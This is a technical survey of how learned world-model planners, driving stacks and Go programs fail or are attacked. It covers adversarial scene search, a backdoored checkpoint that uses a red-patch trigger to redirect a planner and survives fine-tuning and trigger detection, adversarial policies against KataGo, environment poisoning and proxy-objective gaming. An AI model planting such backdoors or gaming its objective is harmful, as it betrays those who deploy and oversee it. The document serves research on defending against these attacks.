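Janner, Du and colleagues introduced Diffuser in 2022 partly because, they argued, a powerful optimiser exploits a learned model until the resulting plans look more like adversarial examples than good trajectories. Diffuser trains a diffusion model on whole recorded trajectories and generates plans from it, which keeps the plans closer to the recorded behaviour. JEPA planners combine a learned model with a separate search, so they face the problem Diffuser was designed to reduce.

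### Failures without an attacker

A plan can fail because the model is wrong or because the solver missed a good plan. Jia and colleagues distinguished these cases by using tasks with a known solution and scoring that solution with the planner's own cost function. If it scored better than every plan the solver had tried, they classed the failure as a search failure. Otherwise they classed it as a scoring failure, because the model had ranked a failed plan at least as high as one that works.

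On Push-T, search failures accounted for 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM, a world model built on a ready-made image encoder, and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM, a related model. The result was the opposite on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, where the known solution never scored better than the solver's candidates. In one task the model predicted that the chosen actions would open a door, but they left it half open.

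On Metaworld, the cost function separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94 when applied to the frames the robot actually reached, but 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The cost function was therefore not the cause of the planner's failures. A simple method that averaged the actions from 30 similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 tasks. Using the model to choose among demonstrations solved at most 87.

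Model exploitation is therefore a real but not universal problem, and it also depends on how accurate the model is for the task. When Jia and colleagues moved the Push-T goal twice as far away, half of DINO-WM's failures became scoring failures.

#### Planners that get stuck

Lee and colleagues studied failures of the AdaJEPA models on pushing tasks, with frozen weights and a solver that follows the gradient of the cost. In 12 of 15 settings, at least 96% of the failures were stalls, in which the block did not move although the model usually predicted progress. With a T-shaped block, the model predicted an improvement of 0.030 per planning step, more than the entire remaining cost at the end of a typical successful episode (0.021).

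At 101 of these stalls, the researchers compared the planner's choice with 51 simple alternatives, each a straight movement followed by a pause, and with eight plans from fresh, randomly started searches. The fresh searches found a lower predicted cost in only 5% to 11% of the stalls. In no stall had the solver missed a better simple alternative that the model scored above staying put. For the T-shaped block, the model scored staying put too favourably in 98% of the stalls. The solver made this worse by starting each search from its previous plan, and since nothing had moved, it found almost the same plan again. With CEM the agent moved about, but the block still stayed in place in at least 90% of failures in the three settings reported.

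These results seem to contradict the Push-T findings of Jia and colleagues, but the studies used different models and solvers. Lee and colleagues also did not score a known solution at each stall, so they could have missed a plan that the model would have scored well. Either way, a stall is degradation because the robot achieves nothing.

Some apparent model errors come from the way the planner scores its plans. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang examined planners that score the last predicted state of a plan but execute only its first part before planning again. Such a planner can choose a plan because of steps the robot never takes. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part fixed planning on Push-T and Two-Room, so the original failures were poor evidence of a bad model.

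#### Searching for ordinary scenes that cause errors

In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for normal starting positions that make a world model predict badly. Their method, BasinLens, needs only the size of the prediction error for each position it tries. It combines a statistical estimate of where errors are likely to be large with small changes to the worst positions found so far.

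Each search method had 64 trials per run to find an arrangement where the error exceeded a high threshold, on a grid of 12,016 permissible Push-T arrangements. BasinLens found one in 54.7% of runs, compared with 10.9% for random search and 40.6% for a standard optimisation method. The difference between BasinLens and the standard method could be due to chance.

The errors extended to nearby arrangements. In a separate test, arrangements next to the worst ones had an average error score of 1.25, about twice the 0.55 for arrangements near randomly chosen ones. In one Two-Room case, changing only the agent's starting position raised the error in its predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels. On fresh random seeds, however, the selected Push-T arrangements scored only about 11% worse than the default start (1.31 against 1.19).

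Someone who can rearrange the scene could use such a search to find arrangements where the model predicts poorly, without altering any pixels. However, Shi and colleagues measured prediction errors, and a large error matters to a planner only if it changes which plan scores best. Their figures also don't show how often such arrangements occur in ordinary use.

### A theorem in favour of latent planning

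*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that, under precisely stated conditions, a JEPA can learn a state that is as good for planning as the true one. LeJEPA is a training method that makes the encodings of related images similar while keeping the overall distribution of encodings Gaussian. LeWorldModel uses the same Gaussian penalty.

Let *z* be the hidden variables of the world, such as the joint angles of a robot arm. An unknown process turns them into an image, and the encoder turns the image into a latent state *h*(*z*). The theory assumes that the hidden variables are independent, that each has a standard Gaussian distribution, and that they change from one image to the next according to

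$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar successive states are. Under these assumptions the best possible LeJEPA encoder is

$$h(z) = Qz,$$

where *Q* is a rotation or reflection. The encoder thus recovers the hidden variables without distorting them.

The proof relies on how strongly features correlate between successive images. The correlation is ρ for a linear feature of *z*, ρ² for a purely quadratic one and ρ³ for a purely cubic one. For ρ = 0.9 these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so any distortion makes successive encodings less alike, which the training penalises. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within the class of worlds they study, only Gaussian hidden variables give this guarantee.

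The theorem on planning builds on this result. If *h*(*z*) = *Qz* and rotating the state does not change the costs, then

$$\hat V^*(h(z_0)) = V^*(z_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat a^*_{1:T}(h(z_0)) = a^*_{1:T}(z_0).$$

Here *V*\* is the lowest achievable cost from the starting state *z*₀, *a*\* is the best plan, and the hats mark their counterparts in latent space. Planning in latent space therefore gives the same plan and the same cost as planning with the true variables. The theorem applies to distance to a goal because rotating the state and the goal together doesn't change that distance. A guardrail on one joint lacks this property, so its designers would first have to find that joint's direction in latent space.

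The theorem assumes that the true effects of actions, translated into latent space, are known. A real planner has to learn them, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem does not rule out the prediction errors that a search can exploit.

#### The robot-arm test

The theory also depends on how the training data were collected. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of the two-jointed Reacher arm. When the joint angles were drawn from a Gaussian distribution and ρ = 0.99, a linear function of the angles explained 95% of the variation in the encodings. When the data came from 10,000 episodes of goal-directed movement, it never explained more than 50%. Predicting the angles from the encodings worked better, explaining about 80% of the variation for both joints at the best spacing between frames.

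They then tested planning by drawing a straight line in latent space between a start and a goal. Over 30 start-goal pairs, the paths from the Gaussian encoder were statistically indistinguishable from straight paths between the true joint angles, while the paths from the goal-directed encoder were longer. This test checks the geometry of the latent space but doesn't involve a search over actions.

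Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk. That is practical for a simulated arm, but a car can't explore public roads at random. Most available driving data are goal-directed, and recovery was worst with that kind of data.

#### What it leaves open about perturbed inputs

The theorem covers only images that the world can produce from some value of *z*. An adversarial perturbation usually creates an image outside that set, so the theorem does not limit how the encoder responds to it. An encoder could satisfy *h*(*z*) = *Qz* for every genuine image and still encode an image as the wrong scene after an invisible change, as happened in the goal-image attack on LeWorldModel.

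The learned model can also make large errors on rare genuine scenes, and an attacker needs only one such scene. Klindt and colleagues prove that small departures from perfect training cause only a small *mean* squared error, but an error of 10 in one scene out of 10,000 adds just 0.01 to that mean.

### Backdoored checkpoints

An attacker who trains the model can plant an error where the planner's search will find it. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker controls the world model's weights only until the model is released. The victim downloads the file of trained weights (the checkpoint) and uses it with their own planner, goals and data. At run time the attacker has to make the trigger, which was mainly a red patch, appear in the camera image.

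A world model doesn't output actions, so the attacker trains the encoder to map every image with the trigger to roughly the same latent state, called the anchor. The attacker also shapes the predictions around the anchor so that the lowest-cost plans begin with an action the attacker has chosen. The training includes a simplified version of CEM for this purpose. When Riaño and colleagues left that part out, the planner's action didn't come close to the chosen one on any triggered step.

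The table gives the results for LeWorldModel. The last column shows how closely the direction of the planner's action matched the direction the attacker chose, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Task | Success, original model | Success, backdoored model without trigger | Success with trigger | Match with attacker's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 81.0% | 78.0% | 10.7% | 0.95 |
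| Two-Room | 88.0% | 86.7% | 28.7% | 0.89 |
| Push-T | 90.0% | 82.0% | 1.3% | 0.88 |
| Cube | 72.0% | 66.7% | 24.7% | 0.69 |

The same trigger produced a match of about zero in clean models, so the backdoor caused the effect. In one Reacher test, the match was 0.02 before the trigger appeared, 0.88 while it was visible and 0.06 afterwards. The planner then completed its original task. Changing the number of CEM samples by a factor of four, or the number of rounds by a factor of ten, did not stop the attack, and a more thorough search finds the planted minimum just as reliably.

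Riaño and colleagues also attacked DreamerV3, which trains a policy on futures that its world model simulates. Although the victim trained a new policy on clean data, on a walking task the trigger cut its score from 961 to 42, and the policy chose the attacker's action on every triggered step.

These attacks make the controller move in a direction the attacker chose in advance, but they do not make it pursue a goal, so the effect on its surroundings depends on the situation. The tests had no guardrails, so they do not demonstrate harm, but it is doubtful that a guardrail relying on the poisoned model's predictions would protect the system. All the tests took place in simulation, and none used a real camera to photograph a printed trigger.

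#### Survival through fine-tuning

A cautious victim might retrain the downloaded model on clean data. On Reacher, Riaño and colleagues tested this and several related repairs, including pruning, which removes some of the network's units, and distillation, which retrains the network to resemble a fine-tuned copy of itself.

| Repair | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Triggered steps close to attacker's action |
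|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 10.6% | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 81% | 8% | 39.2% |
| Pruning 10%, then fine-tuning | 82% | 7% | 38.7% |
| Distillation | 67% | 5% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial pruning of 80% | 32% | 16% | 23.1% |

Fine-tuning made the planner follow the attacker's action less often, but the task still failed in 92% of the episodes with the trigger. The backdoor's effect was then closer to degrading performance than to reliably redirecting the planner. On the DreamerV3 walking task, ordinary fine-tuning had no effect on the redirection. A much higher learning rate removed the backdoor, but the score without the trigger fell from about 950 to the mid-600s.

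Clean data do not activate the backdoor, so fine-tuning on them produces little training signal to remove it. Tests on clean data can miss it for the same reason. When Riaño and colleagues compared four poisoned DreamerV3 models with seven clean ones, three of the poisoned models fell within the normal range on every measure of prediction quality. The fourth stood out, so such tests are still worth running.

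### Pessimism under uncertainty

Against honest errors, the main theoretical remedy is to make the planner avoid plans whose outcomes the model cannot predict well. A pessimistic planner minimises

$$\hat C(a) + \kappa\, u(a),$$

where *Ĉ*(*a*) is the predicted cost of plan *a*, *u*(*a*) is an estimate of how uncertain that prediction is, and κ sets the degree of caution. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted cost of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, while an unusual one has a predicted cost of 4 and an uncertainty of 8. An ordinary planner takes the unusual plan. With κ = 1 the totals are 11 and 12, so the pessimistic planner takes the familiar one.

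If the true error of every plan is at most κ*u*(*a*), the chosen plan *â* satisfies

$$C(\hat a) \le \min_a \big[\,C(a) + 2\kappa\, u(a)\,\big],$$

where *C* is the true cost. The planner therefore does well whenever a good plan exists that the model understands, even if the model is badly wrong about other plans. The guarantee fails if the model is wrong but *u* is small.

Engineers often estimate *u* by training several models (an ensemble) and measuring how much their predictions disagree. This works only if the models make different mistakes. In a simulated driving task in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, the world model lost information about obstacles as it predicted further ahead. The ensemble's disagreement scored 0.52 at identifying obstacles, which is close to chance, so the planner received no warning. An ensemble made by fine-tuning one poisoned checkpoint several times would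 probably share that checkpoint's backdoor.

Most JEPA planners don't estimate uncertainty. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) notes that existing versions predict a single future latent state and proposes predicting a probability distribution instead, but tests this only on a toy system. Staying close to recorded behaviour is a cruder form of pessimism, and is why averaging demonstrations worked well on Metaworld. It suits tasks that resemble the demonstrations but gives up much of the flexibility that planning is meant to provide.

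### Correcting the model

Developers can also train the model on the situations its own planner creates. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does this before deployment, adding trajectories produced by the planner and others chosen adversarially to the training data. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, fine-tuning on the planner's own attempts raised success with the T-shaped block from 53% to 68%.

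AdaJEPA, by Wang and colleagues, keeps correcting the model during use. After each action, it compares the predicted latent state with the observed one and adjusts part of the model by a single gradient step. Lee and colleagues measured 85% success with this method on the same task, and 79% when they instead combined the earlier fine-tuning with a memory of the episode's prediction errors, which changes no weights at run time. Neither method helped when the block was red, a colour it did not have in training, because the encoder's output then contained little information about the block's angle.

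Adaptation can correct an error only after the robot has acted on it, and it relies on the new observation being correct. Nobody appears to have tested it against the LeWorldModel backdoor, but it would probably help little. The attacker trains the model to predict that the chosen action, taken at the anchor, leads back to the anchor. If the next image contains the trigger, the model encodes that image at the anchor too, so prediction and observation would agree, leaving little error to learn from.

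### Detecting triggers and checking provenance

Riaño and colleagues tried to detect the trigger by blending each camera image with several clean ones. The poisoned encoder gives every triggered image the same output, so that output stays unusually stable under blending. This test detected the red patch perfectly. They then trained a different backdoor that blending disables, and detection fell to chance while the attack still hijacked 96% of triggered episodes. Even with perfect detection, the robot would need a safe fallback, because a controller can't decline to act.

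The alternative is to control where the checkpoint comes from. A cryptographic signature proves the file is the one its publisher released, which stops an outsider from swapping it on a download site. It gives no protection if the publisher is malicious or somebody tampered with the model before signing. Publishing the training code and data helps more, because others can retrain the model and compare the results.

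Owners can avoid the risk of a poisoned download by training the model themselves, although they still have to trust their data. Riaño and colleagues note that many world models are small enough for a research laboratory to train. They expect this to change as models grow, and more users will then have to rely on checkpoints they cannot fully inspect.

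## Steering a planner through its surroundings

An attacker can make a planner fail by changing the situation it has to plan for, even if the planner has the right goal, accurate observations and a good model. Lengthening the safe corridor in the earlier example was an attack of this kind. Checks on the planner's inputs cannot catch such an attack, since all the inputs are true.

### A second robot in the way

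Vemprala and Kapoor simulated the attack mentioned earlier, in which one robot moves so as to make the planning problem of another, the target, hard to solve. The attacker looks for the position *q* with the highest condition number:

$$q^\star = \arg\max_q \frac{\lambda_{\max}(q)}{\lambda_{\min}(q)}.$$

The two λ's are the largest and smallest curvatures of the target's cost around its minimum. When they differ greatly, the minimum lies in a long, narrow valley. Gradient descent, the simplest solver, then has to take steps small enough for the steep sides, so it creeps along the flat floor. On a quadratic cost with the best fixed step size, a condition number *c* shrinks the error at each step by a factor of

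$$\frac{c-1}{c+1}.$$

Reducing the error a thousandfold takes 35 steps when *c* is 10 and about 3,450 when *c* is 1,000. A flying robot that needs a new path several times a second may not have time for that many steps.

The attacker cannot see the target's cost function, so it watches how sharply the target swerves and takes a large swerve as a sign of a difficult problem. Vemprala and Kapoor first chose the attacker's positions using a statistical model of these swerves. For the main tests they used a faster rule. When the target is turning to avoid something else, the attacker moves to the side the target is turning towards.

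The experiments used two planners designed for small drones, Loco and Fast, and ran Fast with two solvers. The attacker could move no faster than the target, and each robot had access to the map and the other's position. Each row of the table gives the results of 100 trials on a map crowded with obstacles. The "conservative" setting puts more weight on avoiding collisions.

| Planner (solver) | Setting | Success, no attacker | Success, attacker | Hit the map | Hit the attacker |
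|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loco (BFGS) | Default | 98% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Loco (BFGS) | Conservative | 99% | 53% | 45% | 2% |
| Fast (L-BFGS) | Default | 84% | 11% | 86% | 3% |
| Fast (L-BFGS) | Conservative | 100% | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Fast (SLSQP) | Default | 88% | 16% | 82% | 2% |
| Fast (SLSQP) | Conservative | 100% | 44% | 48% | 8% |

When the second robot flew in a random straight line, the target reached its goal 90% of the time. The failures therefore came mostly from where the attacker placed itself, rather than from the presence of another moving object. On a map with few obstacles, the attacker still increased the computation the solvers needed, but the target rarely hit anything.

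It is less clear that bad conditioning caused the crashes. The condition number occasionally rose sharply during attacks on Loco, the only planner for which Vemprala and Kapoor recorded it. But all three solvers estimate the curvature while solving and partly correct for it, so a narrow valley affects them less than it affects gradient descent. Poor local minima are an equally plausible cause. If the attacker is on one side of the path and a pillar is on the other, the collision cost pushes the path in opposite directions. These pushes can cancel, and the solver settles on a path that is too close to both obstacles.

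The crashes count as harm because the planners' collision term is meant to prevent them. But that term was a penalty rather than a hard limit, and the target, which moved at constant speed, could not brake. A robot that checked its finished path and stopped if the path hit something would have been delayed instead of crashing in many of these cases. Vemprala and Kapoor left planners with hard constraints to future work.

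### Harmless objects that stop a car

An attacker can also exploit a planner's tendency to stop when in doubt. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched self-driving software for situations in which harmless objects make a car stop or give up a manoeuvre. Their tool, PlanFuzz, tests software by feeding it many varied inputs, a method called fuzzing.

PlanFuzz recognises excessive caution using rules for when the car should keep driving, such as when every stationary object is outside its lane. The tool randomly generates boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or vehicles and moves any that don't meet the rule's condition to the nearest position that does. If the car still stops, the tool has found a flaw.

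Most arrangements have no effect, so PlanFuzz also measures how close the software came to stopping. If the code compares the free width of the lane with the width of the car, a shrinking difference counts as progress even if the car keeps driving. The tool keeps the most promising arrangements and varies them further. It took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, compared with 208 seconds when it sampled arrangements at random. A general-purpose fuzzer found none of the flaws in 24 hours.

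Wan and colleagues tested two versions of Baidu's Apollo and one of Autoware, both open-source driving systems, and found nine flaws:

- In lane following, three flaws made the software treat objects or vehicles beside the lane as obstructions.
- At intersections, the software waited for a pedestrian standing off the road, braked for one who was already leaving, or counted parked bicycles as vehicles waiting their turn.
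- In lane changes and overtaking, a vehicle close behind, a vehicle parked beyond the obstruction or a box at the roadside made the car abandon the manoeuvre.

Eight of the flaws could keep the car from ever reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. The ninth caused an emergency stop.

The lane-following flaw in Apollo comes down to arithmetic. The software keeps 0.4 metres from any stationary object, and the narrowest urban lanes are 2.7 metres wide. Objects just outside both edges of such a lane leave

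$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9 \text{ metres},$$

which is less than the car's width of 2.11 metres. The software therefore classifies an empty lane as blocked. Autoware's margin is 1.2 metres, so it has the same problem on wider roads. In a simulation of the complete Autoware system, the car stopped about ten metres before two roadside boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car past two objects by hand and ran Autoware's software on the sensor recordings. It chose to stop in every frame.

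Both systems use hand-written rules, not optimisation, to decide when to stop. An optimisation-based planner with a hard limit on clearance would have the same weakness. Like the corridor robot, it would halt when it had no permissible route.

These results are degradation, because the cars hit nobody and the guardrail worked as its designers specified. A stopped car can still do harm that a rule against collisions doesn't cover, such as blocking a fire station.

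Wan and colleagues attribute one flaw to a probable programming error and the other eight to excessive caution, which is harder to fix. A smaller margin would leave less room for small perception errors, which Sadeghi and colleagues found can cause collisions. A slow car needs less room, so Wan and colleagues suggest making the margin depend on factors such as speed, which would let the car creep past the boxes.

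### Traffic that plans against the planner

Unlike a cardboard box, another driver can respond to what the car does. In *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) generate simulated traffic in which one vehicle works against the car under test, so that weaknesses can be found before they show up in real traffic.

Their method, OMEGA, starts from a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic and adjusts its output by optimisation. For attacks, it solves two linked problems in turn. The tested car looks for a normal drive that avoids collisions, while the attacker maximises

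$$J_{\text{att}}(x_{\text{att}}) - \alpha\, J_{\text{car}}(x_{\text{car}}).$$

The *x*'s are the two vehicles' paths. The first term rewards the attacker for driving plausibly, the second rewards it for disrupting the tested car's drive, and α sets the balance between them. Both paths have to stay close to what the diffusion model would generate, so the attacker cannot swerve across three lanes.

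To choose a move, the attacker has to know how it will affect the tested car's best response. OMEGA gets this from the multiplier on the car's collision constraint, a number that measures how much better the car could do if the constraint were slightly looser. Suppose a car wants to reach the 10-metre mark and scores −(*x* − 10)² for stopping at *x*, and an attacker blocks everything beyond *b*. When *b* is less than 10, the car stops at *b*, and the multiplier is

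$$2(10 - b).$$

It is zero when *b* is greater than 10, because the attacker is not in the way. It is 2 at *b* = 9 and 10 at *b* = 5. The attacker can therefore influence the car only when a constraint is active, and each further metre then does more damage than the last.

In recorded traffic, the tested car was less than three seconds from a collision in 2.2% of frames. In OMEGA's adversarial scenes, that share rose to 11.6%. Vehicles left the road in 15.8% of these scenes, so some of the added danger came from implausible driving.

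Li and colleagues also gave the attacker the planned path of a specific car. Collisions that were the car's own fault rose from 0.02% to 19.5% of scenes for a car that replays its recorded drive, and from 8.0% to 17.25% for one that continues at constant velocity. Neither car reacts to traffic, so these results show that an attacker can obstruct a fixed path, but not that it can defeat a planner that tries to avoid it. A third car, driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, also had more at-fault collisions, but that model is a formula and doesn't optimise. None of the three tests the guardrails in LeCun's proposal.

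### A superhuman planner with the right objective

The drone planners failed partly because their solvers returned bad paths, so a more powerful search might fix the problem. The board game Go is the clearest test of that idea. The objective is correct, because winning is what the designers want. Both players see the whole board, and the rules determine what every move does, so there is no learned model of the board that could be wrong.

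Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

KataGo searches a tree of possible continuations. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position the search reaches. The search needs these estimates because it cannot follow most continuations to the end of the game. The critic in LeCun's architecture similarly estimates outcomes beyond the planner's horizon.

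The attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. This requires being able to run the network on any position, but not being able to read its weights.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

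They trained a second attacker against the patched version of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows how the second attacker did against the unpatched KataGo.

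| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. It still lost most of its games against the attack when searching 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps only slowly because the network that misjudges the ring of stones also evaluates the positions at the end of each line of play. The search finds the mistake only when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

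The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to exploit it too by studying the attacker's games, and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never played in training. Someone can therefore develop an attack on a public system and use it against a private one.

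Losing a game of Go counts as degradation, and it is also the outcome the opponent wants. These results show that a planner with a correct, fixed objective and a very strong search can still make bad decisions against an opponent who looks for its mistakes. They are not evidence of harm, because the game has no guardrails.

#### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions containing such rings. The existing attacker soon stopped winning against a version that used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

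Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each against attackers trained specifically to beat it. The first was the KataGo developers' continued training on ring positions. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why KataGo misjudges large rings, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

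| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article on the same research, and is for the same attacker as the 65%. The other rows have different attackers, so the table does not show that the May 2024 version was weaker than the earlier one.

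All the attackers in the table capture rings, which vary in size and position in ways a human player can easily handle. KataGo apparently learned to defend particular shapes without learning the general principle. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did less well against deeper searches.

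The defences did make attacks require more computation. After the nine rounds, one new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. The attacker that won 42% at 65,536 had used 26% of the defender's computing power in training. Tseng and colleagues also found that KataGo quickly learned to beat any *fixed* attacker, usually more than 95% of the time. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The team therefore thinks training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if researchers can find a way to generate them with less computation.

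A planner in the physical world probably has more weaknesses of this kind than KataGo, because it also has to learn how the world behaves. But KataGo's attackers could practise over a huge number of games at no risk. An attacker can do the same against a robot only with a copy of its planner and a good simulator.

### Making the attacker's choice the best one

KataGo lost because it made mistakes, but an attacker can also steer a planner that makes none, by changing what its actions lead to. In 2008 Zhang and Parkes studied a benign version called policy teaching, in which an interested party offers limited rewards to get a self-interested agent to behave as that party wants. In 2020 Rakhsha and colleagues turned the idea into an attack called environment poisoning, in which the attacker changes the rewards or the effects of actions as little as possible to make a policy of its choice optimal.

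For rewards, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\hat R} \|\hat R - R\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat Q(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ge \hat Q(s,a) + \varepsilon$$

for every state *s* and every action *a* other than π†(*s*), the one the attacker wants there. *R* is the original reward and *R̂* the altered one. *Q̂*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward, under *R̂*, for taking action *a* once and following the attacker's policy from then on. The margin ε makes the attacker's policy clearly better than the alternatives, so that small errors don't undo the attack.

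Checking single departures is enough, because a policy that no single departure improves is optimal. *Q̂* also depends linearly on the altered rewards, so this is a convex problem that standard software can solve even when there are many states. Altering the effects of actions is harder to optimise because *Q̂* depends nonlinearly on the transition probabilities.

#### A choice between two depots

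Suppose a delivery robot can take a parcel to depot A, worth 10 to it, or depot B, worth 6. An attacker wants the parcel at B, with a margin of ε = 1. If the attacker adds *x* to the value of B and takes *y* from the value of A, the robot chooses B when

$$x + y \ge (10 - 6) + \gamma (V_A - V_B) + 1.$$

*V*_A and *V*_B are the values of the robot's future after each choice, and γ is the discount factor. If the future is the same either way, a total change of 5 is enough. If going to B lowers the robot's future value by 20 and γ is 0.9, the attacker needs a total change of 4 + 18 + 1 = 23. Making a planner do something with lasting bad consequences therefore takes a larger change, provided that its model predicts those consequences.

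The attacker could instead change the effects of actions. If blocking the entrance to A reduces the chance of a successful trip to *p*, and a failed trip is worth nothing, A is worth 10*p*. With equal futures, the robot prefers B by the required margin once *p* falls to 0.5, so the attacker has to block the entrance half the time.

LeCun's rule against modifying the intrinsic cost prevents an attacker from editing *R* directly. It does not prevent this second attack, because the cost applies to predicted states and the attacker changes which states follow from which actions. The attacker thereby redirects the planner without causing it to make an error.

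### Threats and bribes

A bribe raises the value of the action the attacker wants, while a threat lowers the value of the alternative. In the depot example, with equal futures, either one requires a change of 5 in value. The attacker has to pay the bribe every time the robot goes to B, but never has to carry out a successful threat, because the robot never goes to A.

A threat influences the planner only to the extent that its model predicts the attacker will carry it out. If the predicted probability is 0.1, the threatened loss must exceed 40 for the robot to prefer B, since 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 6. A world model that treats people as moving obstacles predicts no such reaction, so threats and bribes have no effect on its planner. They can work once developers improve the model enough to predict how people will respond to the robot.

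A large enough bribe will outweigh a guardrail written as a penalty, but not a hard limit. Both kinds of guardrail, however, can make a planner more vulnerable to threats. Suppose a security robot keeps a door shut, and opening it would cost 50 under the task objective. Its guardrail adds 1,000 to any predicted outcome in which somebody gets hurt. An attacker threatens to injure a bystander unless the robot opens the door. If the model predicts that the attacker would do so with probability *p*, and that opening the door removes the danger, the robot opens it when

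$$1{,}000\,p > 50, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 0.05.$$

With a penalty of 10,000, the threat works at any probability above 0.005. A heavier penalty protected the corridor robot against an attacker who lengthened the safe route, but here it lets the attacker succeed with a less credible threat. A hard limit of 1% on the predicted probability of injury is no better, because it rules out keeping the door shut whenever *p* is above 0.01.

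Attackers would have little reason to threaten a robot known to ignore threats. A planner that chooses the plan with the best predicted score afresh in each situation cannot keep to such a policy, because giving in scores best once the threat has been made. Designers could make the planner's score exclude injuries that other people would deliberately cause in response to the robot's choice. The world model would then have to distinguish a threat from a warning, such as a worker's shout that someone will get hurt if the robot doesn't open the door.

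A simpler option is a guardrail that covers only the robot's own actions, such as LeCun's example of not running people over. An attacker can't manipulate a robot with this kind of guardrail by threatening to hurt somebody else, but the robot will also do nothing to prevent an injury that it could easily prevent.

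## What happens when the objective omits something that matters

Every written objective leaves something out, because nobody can list in advance everything they care about. A guardrail limited to the robot's own actions is one example. Such a gap is a form of objective misspecification, a difference between the objective a system optimises and what its designers want. It exists whether or not anybody attacks the system.

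Misspecification is common because designers usually have to optimise a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what they want. A video site can measure how long people watch, but not whether they are glad they watched. The two are often correlated, until the site optimises for watch time and starts recommending whatever is hardest to switch off. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates this to a classic problem in economics, in which an employer can reward only measurable results, so employees produce those and neglect everything else.

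### A robot that neglects its brakes

Suppose a robot divides three hours a day between sorting parcels (*x*₁ hours), packing them (*x*₂) and maintaining its own brakes (*x*₃). Its owner's true utility is

$$U = \ln x_1 + \ln x_2 + \ln x_3,$$

so each extra minute on a job is worth less than the last, and neglecting any job completely is disastrous. The best division is one hour each, which gives *U* = 0. The designers forgot about maintenance, however, and the robot maximises ln *x*₁ + ln *x*₂. It therefore does as little maintenance as its timetable allows and splits the remaining time equally between sorting and packing.

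| Minimum maintenance in the timetable | Proxy objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 6 minutes | 0.74 | −1.56 |
| 36 seconds (0.01 hours) | 0.80 | −3.80 |
| 3.6 seconds | 0.81 | −6.10 |

The proxy cannot rise above 0.81, but the true utility can fall without limit. Most of the loss comes from the last small gains in the proxy. Cutting maintenance from six minutes to 36 seconds raises the proxy by 0.06 and lowers the owner's true utility by 2.24.

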